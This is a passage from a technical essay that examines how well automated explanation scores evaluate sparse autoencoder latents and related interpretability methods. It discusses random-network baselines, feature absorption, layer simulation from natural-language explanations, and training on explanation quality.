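Here the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations. If the floor is 0.5 for both reconstructors, and the original has a similarity of 0.8 and the independent one 0.65, the adjusted score drops from 0.6 to 0.3, so half of the apparent success depends on the particular pair.

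The same test could be applied to the directions in GPT-2 XL, with a different simulator or a person predicting each direction's activations on fresh text from its explanation. van der Ben and colleagues already use Gemini Flash as a simulator for latents, so testing with another model needs no new method. A weaker simulator would lower every score, so the experimenter should also run it on ordinary neurons that scored about 0.7 with GPT-4. If scores fell much more for the optimised directions than for those neurons, the loop had partly fitted the directions to how GPT-4 interprets the explanations.

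## Dictionaries judged by explanation scores

Gao's loop adjusted each direction to raise its simulation score. With sparse autoencoders, researchers usually compute explanation scores only after training. They then compare dictionaries by these scores and keep the designs and settings that do well. This is weaker optimisation than training on the score, but it can favour the same shortcuts.

### Three cheap ways to score well

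Suppose someone added the explanation score to the usual loss, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, write as the first two terms here:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(f) - \beta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j$$

The first two terms are the usual penalty on poor reconstruction and a sparsity penalty on the latents' activations $f$. In the third, $s_j$ is the score of latent $j$, $m$ is the number of latents, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the score. None of the dictionaries in this section was trained with this formula, though researchers have trained some networks directly on a measure of explanation quality. Some designs replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed budget of active latents. A TopK dictionary keeps only the $k$ strongest latents at each token, and a Batch TopK dictionary shares its budget across a batch of tokens.

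A dictionary of ten latents might have nine that score 0.9 and a tenth, which responds to mathematical writing in general, that scores 0.6, for an average of 0.87. Splitting the tenth latent into ten narrow ones for algebra, geometry and so on would raise the average to 0.93 if each scored 0.95. Tying latents to single tokens could also raise it, since a latent for the word "theorem" is very easy to describe and predict. The crudest method is to drop the tenth latent, which raises the average to 0.90 and moves whatever the latent represented into the reconstruction error $x-\hat{x}$.

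The loss would discourage dropping a latent, because that makes the reconstruction worse, but someone who looks only at explanation scores would not see this. The average score also gives every latent the same weight, whether it accounts for a tenth of the variance or a thousandth.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Latents tied to single tokens can appear even if the subject model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

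| Version of the model | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, but fixed for each token | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Fresh noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

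The dictionaries were TopK autoencoders of the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Each was trained on 100 million tokens of text. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B write the explanations and judge the marked tokens in the fuzzing test. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct marking gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

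In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores were also similar across the versions, and in many settings the dictionaries reconstructed activations about equally well. Training dictionaries on a billion tokens for a subset of the models gave much the same results.

The control suggests where the scores come from. Its weights are those of the trained model, but the word "small" has a different vector every time it occurs, so no latent can learn to recognise it. In the randomised versions, each token keeps the same vector throughout. Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why random weights need not destroy this information. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds the strengths of the features, the columns of $D$ are their directions,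 and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same features are active at the same strengths, so a dictionary may still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, the outputs of a small random network with a ReLU were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore preserve sparse structure and also create some, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

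Many latents in the randomised models look like token detectors. One in layer 12 has its strongest activations on "small". Another, in the step-0 model, responds to "trainers", whether the word means sports shoes or people. The explanations sometimes miss a simple pattern. A latent in layer 20 fires on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

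To measure how far a latent depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues took its strongest examples and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and $\log n$ if it is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. In the trained models entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout, so a high value can also mean that a latent responds to nothing in particular.

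Entropy and fuzzing scores together separate the versions much better. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents whose activation was spread over more tokens tended to have lower scores. The relation was weaker in the trained model, where some latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. These latents are the best candidates for features the network has learned, but the average score gives each of them no more weight than a detector for "small". A researcher who kept only the highest-scoring latents would probably keep too many token detectors, even in a trained model.

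Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that a dictionary's features are interesting. They don't claim that dictionaries find nothing in trained networks beyond what they find in random ones. One could also argue that the scores are correct, since a random network does carry token identities forward and a latent that detects "small" is easy to explain. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that these metrics don't necessarily distinguish learned computation from structure that exists without training.

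By contrast, Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores effectively distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, according to Heap and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because Heap and colleagues' randomised models also scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. They also mention a study of chess models in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a single word is often a meaningful concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to a rare input in the same way. If so, random networks are an especially demanding baseline for language.

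### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity term causes a different problem in trained networks. Splitting breaks a general feature such as "mathematics" into narrower latents for algebra and geometry. In absorption, a general latent remains but has exceptions. For example, a latent might respond to words that start with S but not to "short", because a latent for that word also encodes its first letter.

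A small example shows why sparsity encourages this. Suppose 100 words start with S, and one of them is "short". The feature "starts with S" has strength 3 at all 100 words, and the feature "the word 'short'" has strength 4 only at "short". If the two directions are at right angles, a single latent pointing between them can represent both features at "short" with an activation of 5, since $3^2+4^2=5^2$. The general "starts with S" latent can then stay at zero there.

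| Arrangement | Total activation | Active latents at "short" | Sum of the two latents' norms over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 304 | 2 | 34.0 |
| Absorption | 302 | 1 | 34.9 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the activations perfectly. A penalty on total activation and a limit on the number of active latents both favour absorption. The measure in the last column favours separate latents. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of squared activations over the whole batch, then adds the two results.

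Jin and colleagues built a training penalty on this difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2\left(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ over a batch. The latent whose direction is most similar to that of $i$ is $j(i)$, and $\rho_i$ is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero. In the example, $\rho$ is 0 for the separate latents and 0.6 under absorption, so the penalty applies only under absorption.

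They tested it on Batch TopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B, an open model. Across five training runs, the average absorption rate fell from 0.191 to 0.066, while the detection score, which is GPT-5-mini's accuracy on unseen excerpts, stayed at 0.931. This score alone would have given no reason to prefer the dictionaries with far less absorption.

The detection score isn't always this insensitive. When Jin and colleagues added the penalty to an ordinary TopK dictionary, the absorption rate fell from 0.268 to 0.075 and the score rose from 0.876 to 0.923. It is unclear how much of that rise came from the reduced absorption, since the penalty also made the latents' directions less alike.

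### What selection by score would choose

Jin and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty, so the results show which dictionary someone would choose by explanation score. In the table, the KL score measures how little the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. It is 1 if they do not change, and 0 if they change as much as when the activations are set to zero.

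| Weight of the penalty | Detection score | Absorption rate | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.199 | 0.960 |
| 0.1 | 0.929 | 0.193 | 0.963 |
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.173 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.135 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.059 | 0.963 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.043 | 0.952 |
| Variant that ignores similarity | 0.987 | 0.052 | 0.844 |

Among the ordinary settings, the dictionary with a weight of 0.5 has the highest detection score, but that weight removes little of the absorption. Jin and colleagues instead chose a weight of 5, which greatly reduced absorption without harming reconstruction. The ordinary scores are close together and, judging by the spread of the five repeated runs, two runs with identical settings could easily differ by 0.01, so the highest score would partly reflect chance.

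The result for the variant in the last row is harder to attribute to chance. This variant omits the factor $\rho^2$, so it penalises pairs of latents whether or not they point in similar directions. It has by far the highest detection score and by far the worst reconstruction, which damages the model's predictions about four times as much as the standard version does. This would be expected if the dictionary had left the difficult content in the reconstruction error, but Jin and colleagues did not examine where the lost information went. It is also a single run, and the dictionary with a weight of 10 lost some reconstruction accuracy without gaining in score.

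Heap and colleagues report a similar case. They trained a very small dictionary for Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and four latents active at each token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than those of the standard dictionaries, but its explanation scores were similar. The scores alone therefore do not show how much of the model's activity the small dictionary leaves out.

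### Texts on which a latent should fire

Absorption is one reason a latent may fail to activate on text that fits its explanation. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured such failures more generally in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a latent, asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of those texts that activate it. They used excerpts rather than the latent's explanation because a careless explanation could itself cause failures.

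They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 latents with a detection score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and detection score was only 0.24. The failures don't seem to result from badly written texts. In a blinded check, human raters judged 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate their latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of excerpts that activated it.

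A latent that fires on only some of the texts that fit its explanation can still score well in detection, because the active excerpts come only from texts on which it fired. The fitting texts it missed lower its score only if they are sampled as inactive excerpts, and they may be rare in a small random sample. False predictions can add up, however, when a simulator runs on text at its natural frequencies.

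Choosing dictionaries by explanation score could lower sensitivity. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger dictionaries had more interpretable latents, but they found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell with size in all seven types of dictionary they compared. These averages exclude rare latents and those that often fail to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which together made up 51 per cent of latents at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger. The averages therefore describe a more selective sample of latents as dictionaries grow.

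### Explanation scores and steering

Some researchers want to use latents for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each dictionary's detection score with its steering score. A language model rates the steered output from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, whether it follows the instruction and how fluently it reads. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

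The rank correlation between the two scores, Kendall's $\tau_b$, was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, the dictionary with the higher detection score also steers better in about 65 per cent of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more. Each level of sparsity had only 15 dictionaries, so most of the figures for individual levels are very uncertain.

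To find latents that steer well, Wang and colleagues then amplified each one and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. Using only the latents with large changes at least roughly doubled the average steering score, from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40. The correlation between a dictionary's detection score and its percentage improvement was −0.07, compatible with zero. They take this to mean that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes among the most effective latents. But a percentage improvement depends on the starting point. A dictionary that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200 per cent, while one that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 gains only 100 per cent but steers better. The result shows only that detection scores don't predict which dictionaries gain most, in percentage terms, from choosing latents carefully.

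In another example, Jin and colleagues measured how well removing latents from their dictionaries stops a classifier from relying on a spurious correlation. The best result, 0.117, came from a Matryoshka dictionary, in which smaller subsets of the latents must also reconstruct the activations by themselves. The Batch TopK dictionary scored only 0.035, although its detection score was slightly higher than the Matryoshka dictionary's, at 0.921 against 0.912.

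None of this shows which latents the subject model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's usefulness and its role in the model's own computation as separate claims that need separate tests. Steering can work through a route the model doesn't normally use, and patching along a direction can make an unused signal look important. A weak correlation between explanation scores and steering is therefore a problem mainly for someone who wants to use the scores to choose latents for steering.

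### What the scores still distinguish, and tests without explanations

Defenders of explanation scores can reply that the scores do rule out some bad dictionaries. Heap and colleagues' noise control scored near chance. None of the randomised models did, but those models have token detectors that an explanation can describe. Cunningham and colleagues' latents also scored higher than raw neurons, including on random text. When Heap and colleagues trained a dictionary for Pythia-1B on only a million tokens, its explanation scores fell sharply in the later layers, so some training failures do lower the scores. A low score is a reasonable warning sign, but it could also come from a poor explanation of a good latent. Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity and low detection scores and found that most looked interpretable.

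One response is to evaluate latents without explanations, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) do with intruder detection in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. A person or a language model sees five short excerpts, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the one that doesn't. Marks show the active tokens in the four real examples and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

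Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2-135M, and were right 65 per cent of the time. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's results had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Their accuracy correlated less closely with explanation scores (0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection), so these scores only partly measure how easily a person recognises a latent's pattern.

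Paulo and Belrose took all four real examples in each test from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so they could compare strong activations with weak ones. Accuracy was lower for the weakest tenths but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable latents it stayed above 75 per cent throughout. In another version, all five excerpts activated the latent, and the intruder came from a different tenth than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest examples 51 per cent of the time. If most latents were simply on or off with a single meaning, it should have done little better than chance.

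Intruder detection removes the effect of badly worded explanations, but not the advantage of simple latents. For the latent that responds to "trainers", four excerpts would have that word marked and the fifth would have something else, so the test would be very easy. The test also does not penalise a latent for failing to activate on other texts about the same thing, because the intruder comes from excerpts that activate different latents. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised models. Applying intruder detection to their dictionaries would show how much of the 65 per cent could be reached without any learning in the subject model.

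## A layer replaced by simulations of its explanations

Explanation scores and intruder detection both test latents one at a time. Another test is to run a network on simulated activations for a whole layer and measure how well it still predicts text. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this with one layer of a small model in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. The model predicted text about as well as it would have with the layer's output deleted.

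### Simulating 32,768 latents

The subject model was Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose first replaced the MLP in its sixth layer with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The encoder $W_1$ computes activations for 32,768 latents, TopK keeps the 32 largest, and $W_2$ turns those into an output. The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ adds a linear function of the input to that output, which improved the approximation without lowering the explanation scores.

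They then replaced the encoder with a language model. An explainer had written one sentence about each latent, based on text that activates it. Llama 3 8B read this sentence and a passage, and rated from 0 to 9 how well the passage's last token fitted the sentence. The prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. Each passage took 32,768 predictions, one for each latent, and the 10,000 passages in the test took 327 million.

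The simulation covered only the last token of each passage, so later layers presumably still received real activations from all earlier tokens. Simulating every token could do more damage.

The raw predictions were unusable, because Llama predicted strong activations far too often, by several orders of magnitude. Paulo and Belrose corrected this with quantile normalisation, which they fitted separately for each latent:

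$$\tilde a = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(\hat a)\big)$$

Here $F_{\text{pred}}(\hat a)$ is the share of the latent's predictions that are no higher than $\hat a$, and $F_{\text{true}}^{-1}$ gives the real activation at the same rank. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, only the top thousandth of its predictions stay above zero, and the highest prediction becomes the latent's highest real activation. The order of the predictions doesn't change, so a token that Llama wrongly ranked near the top stays there. The normaliser also supplies each latent's real frequency and range of strengths, so the rewritten layer relies on more than the explanations.

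### Little better than deletion

Even with its real activations, the transcoder raised the loss to about that of a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that had seen 25 per cent of the training data. With every latent simulated, the loss matched that of a checkpoint at 10 to 15 per cent, and setting the layer's output to zero had a statistically similar effect. Without quantile normalisation, the model did about as badly as one that had barely begun training. These comparisons are rough, because the checkpoints' loss on these passages doesn't fall steadily over training. Paulo and Belrose report similar results for a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, using 1,000 passages.

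They also simulated only some of the latents and kept the real activations of the rest. Simulating the latents with the highest detection scores did slightly less damage than zeroing, while simulating randomly chosen latents did more damage than zeroing. Detection scores therefore help identify which latents a simulation can replace, although this advantage disappears when every latent is simulated. Without normalisation, the explanations were too imprecise to simulate even 20 per cent of the latents while preserving the model's performance.

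Paulo and Belrose describe the deletion baseline both as zeroing the MLP's output and as predicting that every latent is inactive. These aren't equivalent, because the transcoder still outputs $W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$ when no latents are active. Their plot of the comparison also uses the median absolute change in loss, which counts improvements as damage and is little affected by rare but very large errors.

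The explanations could carry information even though simulating from them does no better than deletion. Suppose all latents have equal strength and perpendicular directions, and the damage is proportional to the squared error. Predicting none of the 32 active latents leaves an error of 32 units. Predicting 32 latents, of which $k$ are right, leaves an error of $2(32-k)$, because each wrong guess adds a false latent and leaves out a real one. The simulation must therefore get half its guesses right to match deletion, and random guesses would do about twice as much damage as deletion.

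Quantile normalisation increases the error because it gives uncertain guesses the full strength of real activations. If half the guesses are right, halving every predicted activation would reduce the error from 32 to 24. With the same explanations, a normaliser that shrank uncertain predictions might have done better than deletion.

The rewritten model did beat deletion in one version of the experiment. That version took the normaliser's target distribution from the real activations on the test passages instead of the usual 10 million tokens of text. Paulo and Belrose expect the two versions to converge with about 100,000 passages, which was too many for them to simulate.

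This better result may depend on information that a real application wouldn't have. An average latent is active on one token in 1,024, so it fires about ten times in 10,000 passages and about once in 1,000 passages. The distribution on the test passages shows exactly how often each latent fires there, including which latents never fire. Better calibration could also explain the improvement, and a larger test would help to separate these two explanations.

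### Many inactive latents for every active one

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to low specificity, the share of inactive latents that the simulator correctly predicts to be inactive. At each token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not. A simulator with 99 per cent specificity would wrongly activate a little over 320 of them, ten times the true number of active latents. They measured a specificity of only around 80 per cent.

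This problem barely shows up in a balanced test, which has equal numbers of active and inactive cases. The following table assumes that the simulator correctly identifies 90 per cent of active latents (its sensitivity).

| Specificity | Score on a balanced test | False activations per token | Predicted activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 6,547 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 327 | 8% |
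| 99.9% | 94.95% | 33 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 94.995% | 3 | 90% |

As specificity rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent, the balanced score rises by half a percentage point, while the share of predicted activations that are real rises from 8 to 90 per cent. The detection scores in this experiment came from 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts per latent. A simulator with 99 per cent specificity has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 100 inactive excerpts, so a perfect detection score is weak evidence of which row of the table applies. Telling the rows apart would take thousands of inactive excerpts per latent.

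Quantile normalisation removes most false activations, but it removes real ones too. If a latent is active on 10 of 10,000 tokens, a simulator with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity predicts activity on about 109 tokens, 9 of them correctly. The normaliser keeps only the ten highest predictions. If Llama's ratings don't separate the 9 real cases from the 100 false ones, fewer than one of the ten will be right on average. Specificity then rises to 99.9 per cent, but sensitivity falls from 90 to about 8 per cent. Paulo and Belrose report the same kind of trade-off but give no figures for it.

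### Explanations, simulator or latents

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the explanations need more detail. A weak simulator, or latents that have no short description, could also have produced the same failure. Latents with higher detection scores had higher sensitivity and specificity in the simulation, but this doesn't show which cause was responsible, because a simple latent would do better on both tests in all three cases.

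There is good reason to think many explanations are poor. The explainer is usually given 32-token excerpts, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that such short excerpts make complex patterns harder to identify. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to write explanations, gives two examples of descriptions that were too broad. Neuronpedia described one latent as web development instructions, but texts generated from that description did not activate it. The trained explainer identified the Dart programming language instead, and texts generated from its explanation activated the latent strongly. The other latent was explained as third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A short description fit each latent, but the first explainer missed it. These two examples were selected, so they can't show how often this happens.

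Llama 3 8B may also have been too weak. In their work on intruder detection, Paulo and Belrose note that simulation needs fairly large language models to give meaningful results. Rating a single token correctly is also harder than making a detection judgement about a whole excerpt.

Other latents may be hard to describe by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words about reputation but has no simple explanation in terms of its input. Its effect can be described in a few words, but to predict when it fires, a simulator would have to predict when the model is about to use such a word.

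Further experiments could separate these causes without simulating the whole layer. One experiment could give the same explanations for a few hundred latents to a much larger simulator. Another could show the simulator activating excerpts instead of the explanations. If the excerpts helped a lot, the explanations had left out something important. If neither change helped, the latents would be the more likely cause. Calibration needs a separate check, because changing only the normaliser's target distribution was enough to beat deletion.

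### Preserved performance as a training objective

Training a network to keep predicting well when simulations replace its activations would penalise problems that an average simulation score ignores. False activations would be weighted by how often they occur in ordinary text. Weak activations would be weighted by their effect, so shrinking them would not improve the objective if later layers enlarged them again. Simulating many units together would also destroy signals that exist only in combinations, such as the past-tense signal in the constructed pair of neurons.

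The choice of measure matters. Researchers often report the share of the loss that a replacement recovers, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the original model's loss, $L_{\text{replaced}}$ is its loss with the replacement, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when the activations are zero. This measure is a reasonable way to compare replacements for a fixed model, but a poor target for training the model itself. If the three losses are 3.2, 3.5 and 3.6, the replacement recovers a quarter of the loss. If the original model's loss rises to 3.4 and the other two stay the same, the replacement recovers half. Training on both $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{replaced}}$ would avoid this problem.

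The dictionary's own errors also affect the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a sparse autoencoder alone raised the loss of Pythia-160M by 0.16 nats, from 3.95. Replacing $L_{\text{clean}}$ with the loss under the dictionary's real activations would isolate the damage due to simulation. The training objective should still penalise the dictionary's errors, though, because otherwise the network's computation could move into them undetected.

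The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation required. Llama 3 8B has about 50 times as many parameters as the subject model, and Paulo and Belrose called it 32,768 times per simulated token. Even if each call processed only one token, simulating one layer would take over a million times as much computation as running the whole original model. Their transcoder was trained on 8 billion tokens, and simulating the layer on that many tokens would require about 260 trillion predictions. Simulating a random 1 per cent of the latents at each token would take less computation, but a given pair of latents would then be sampled together only once in 10,000 tokens, so a signal that depends on both would rarely affect the objective.

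Training the encoder is a separate problem, because once simulated activations replace its output, the loss no longer depends directly on $W_1$. Gradient descent could train $W_2$ and the later layers to compensate for the simulator's mistakes, but it wouldn't train the encoder to produce latents that are easier to explain. The encoder still affects the explanations and the normaliser, but ordinary gradients can't pass through written explanations. One remedy is to add a penalty on the difference between real and simulated activations, which would train the encoder to match its explanations more closely. Another is to use the rewritten network's performance as a reward in reinforcement learning, but this would need many more simulations.

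An optimiser could also move the difficult computation to a part of the network that no simulation replaces. Other layers could perform it, or the transcoder's skip connection could carry information around the latents. Paulo and Belrose chose a single layer because they expected rewriting every MLP at once to make the model unusable.

The simulator's own abilities are harder to guard against. Llama is given both the passage and the explanation, and it is a better language model than Pythia-160M. The subject model might develop latents with explanations such as "the next word is a colour", which Llama can simulate by predicting the next word itself. The rewritten network could then predict text very well, even better than the original, although the explanations would describe hardly any of the steps the original uses to make its predictions. Rewarding agreement with the original model's outputs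 would remove the incentive to outperform it, but Llama could still reach the same outputs in a different way.

### Explanations trained to rebuild activations

Natural language autoencoders show how explanations can change under a related objective. Their verbaliser and reconstructor train together while the subject model stays fixed. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the reconstructions capture about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations from three Claude models. In one test, the developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and steered the model with the resulting difference in the vector. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

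Generating these descriptions takes much less computation than simulating a whole dictionary, though Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) still calls it impractical for every token of a long transcript. Each description also covers only one activation vector on one text, whereas the explanation of a latent has to predict the latent's behaviour on any text.

Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models. As training went on, the descriptions contained more information about the specific text, but also more claims the text did not support and more writing defects. Across each training run, the correlation between reconstruction quality and an index of these two faults was between 0.78 and 0.96.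 Measures that change steadily during training tend to correlate, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes the faults.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing found that usefulness can also decline. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that information useful for reconstruction may have displaced information that would help a person. In the extreme case, a verbaliser could repeat the original text, and the reconstructor could recover the activation from that text without any description of what the activation represents.

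Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding claims that a language model judged true and penalising those it judged false. Over a full training run, this made the descriptions vague and hedged, so they used the reward only in a short final phase. There, it made the claims more accurate but somewhat reduced sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward correct information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the remaining two average to zero, as all four do, so the reconstructor can't use it to reduce its expected squared error. Scoring the subject model's predictions could reward this information if later layers respond differently to horizontal and vertical activations.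 But a false description could still earn a high reward if it led the reconstructor to an activation with the right effect on those predictions.

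## Networks trained directly on a measure of explanation quality

Natural language autoencoders leave the subject model fixed. One could instead train that model, or a dictionary, until a language model can explain its units well. No published run appears to have done this by putting a neuron-explanation score into the loss. The closest experiments either reward explanations of a network's answers or outputs, or choose the explanations before training the neurons.

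### Reasoning trained to predict a model's answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model using how well its own explanations let a simulator predict its answers. The explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They added a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and let the model reason and answer. The simulator read all of this and predicted what the model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was correct, the reasoning became a positive training example. If not, the model rewrote its reasoning up to ten times until the simulator succeeded, and training made the original version less likely.

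A second simulator saw the answer but not the reasoning, so comparing the two simulators shows how much the reasoning contributed. In the experiments with hints, the main simulator's score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets for gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The answer-only simulator's score stayed level, so the reasoning had become more informative. On one dataset, the main simulator's detection rate for answers changed by a hint rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Scores improved much less for hints against an answer. For a larger model, they rose from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of one.

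Another set of experiments replaced the hints with related questions, and the gains were only a point or two. On two of the four datasets, the answer-only simulator also improved, and Hase and Potts attribute the gain there to the model's answers becoming more consistent. The network had raised the score by becoming easier to predict, without giving better explanations. A neuron trained on its simulation score could likewise raise it by responding to something simpler.

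### Explanations chosen before the neurons

*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) adds a layer of $k$ neurons to a pretrained language model and assigns each neuron a concept in advance. A later version, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), gives the training objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{Sim}\big(a_\theta(x),\,S(x)\big)$$

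where $a_\theta(x)$ lists the activations of the $k$ neurons on text $x$, $S(x)$ lists how strongly each concept applies to that text, and Sim is the cosine similarity of the two lists after normalising them and cubing every entry, which gives the most extreme entries most of the weight. This is close to a simulation score in which concept scores take the place of simulated activations. It compares many neurons on one text, though, where the simulation score compares one neuron across many tokens.

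A linear layer then learns to classify texts from these neurons. Because the neurons learn their concepts first, their objective doesn't reward encoding useful information in weak activations. Weak activations may still contain some, and the linear layer can use it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) trains on the task and the concepts together, so the incentive to encode extra information is stronger. Each concept has a vector whose length must predict the concept's label. The vector's direction could carry other information that helps with the task, unless the paper's additional alignment losses prevent it.

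*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the losses of sparse autoencoders to a language model's training loss. Its tests measure how sparse the latents are and how much the model's loss rises when the autoencoders' reconstructions replace its activations. Both measures are close to the training objective, so an improvement doesn't show that the latents are easier to explain.

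Some researchers have tuned only the training settings. In *This Looks Better than That* (2024), the networks classify images by comparing parts of them with learned prototypes. Tuning for both accuracy and a prototype score gave a prototype score of 81.4 and accuracy of 86.2 per cent, compared with 67.6 and 86.4 per cent when tuning for accuracy alone. The paper illustrates the difference with two prototypes per model, but shows only the five images most similar to each, so weaker matches are not examined. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made concepts clearer but also more redundant. It also found that a sparsity penalty improved its interpretability measures overall.

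### ExpO: outputs that a linear model can predict

The nearest precedent with an explanation's accuracy in the loss is older and has nothing to do with language models. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trained networks on tables of data so that simple linear models could predict their outputs. They called the method ExpO, for explanation-based optimisation. Their main measure, neighbourhood fidelity, is the error of a linear explanation $g$ of the network $f$ at points near an input $x$:

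$$F(f,g,N_x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(g(x')-f(x'))^2\big]$$

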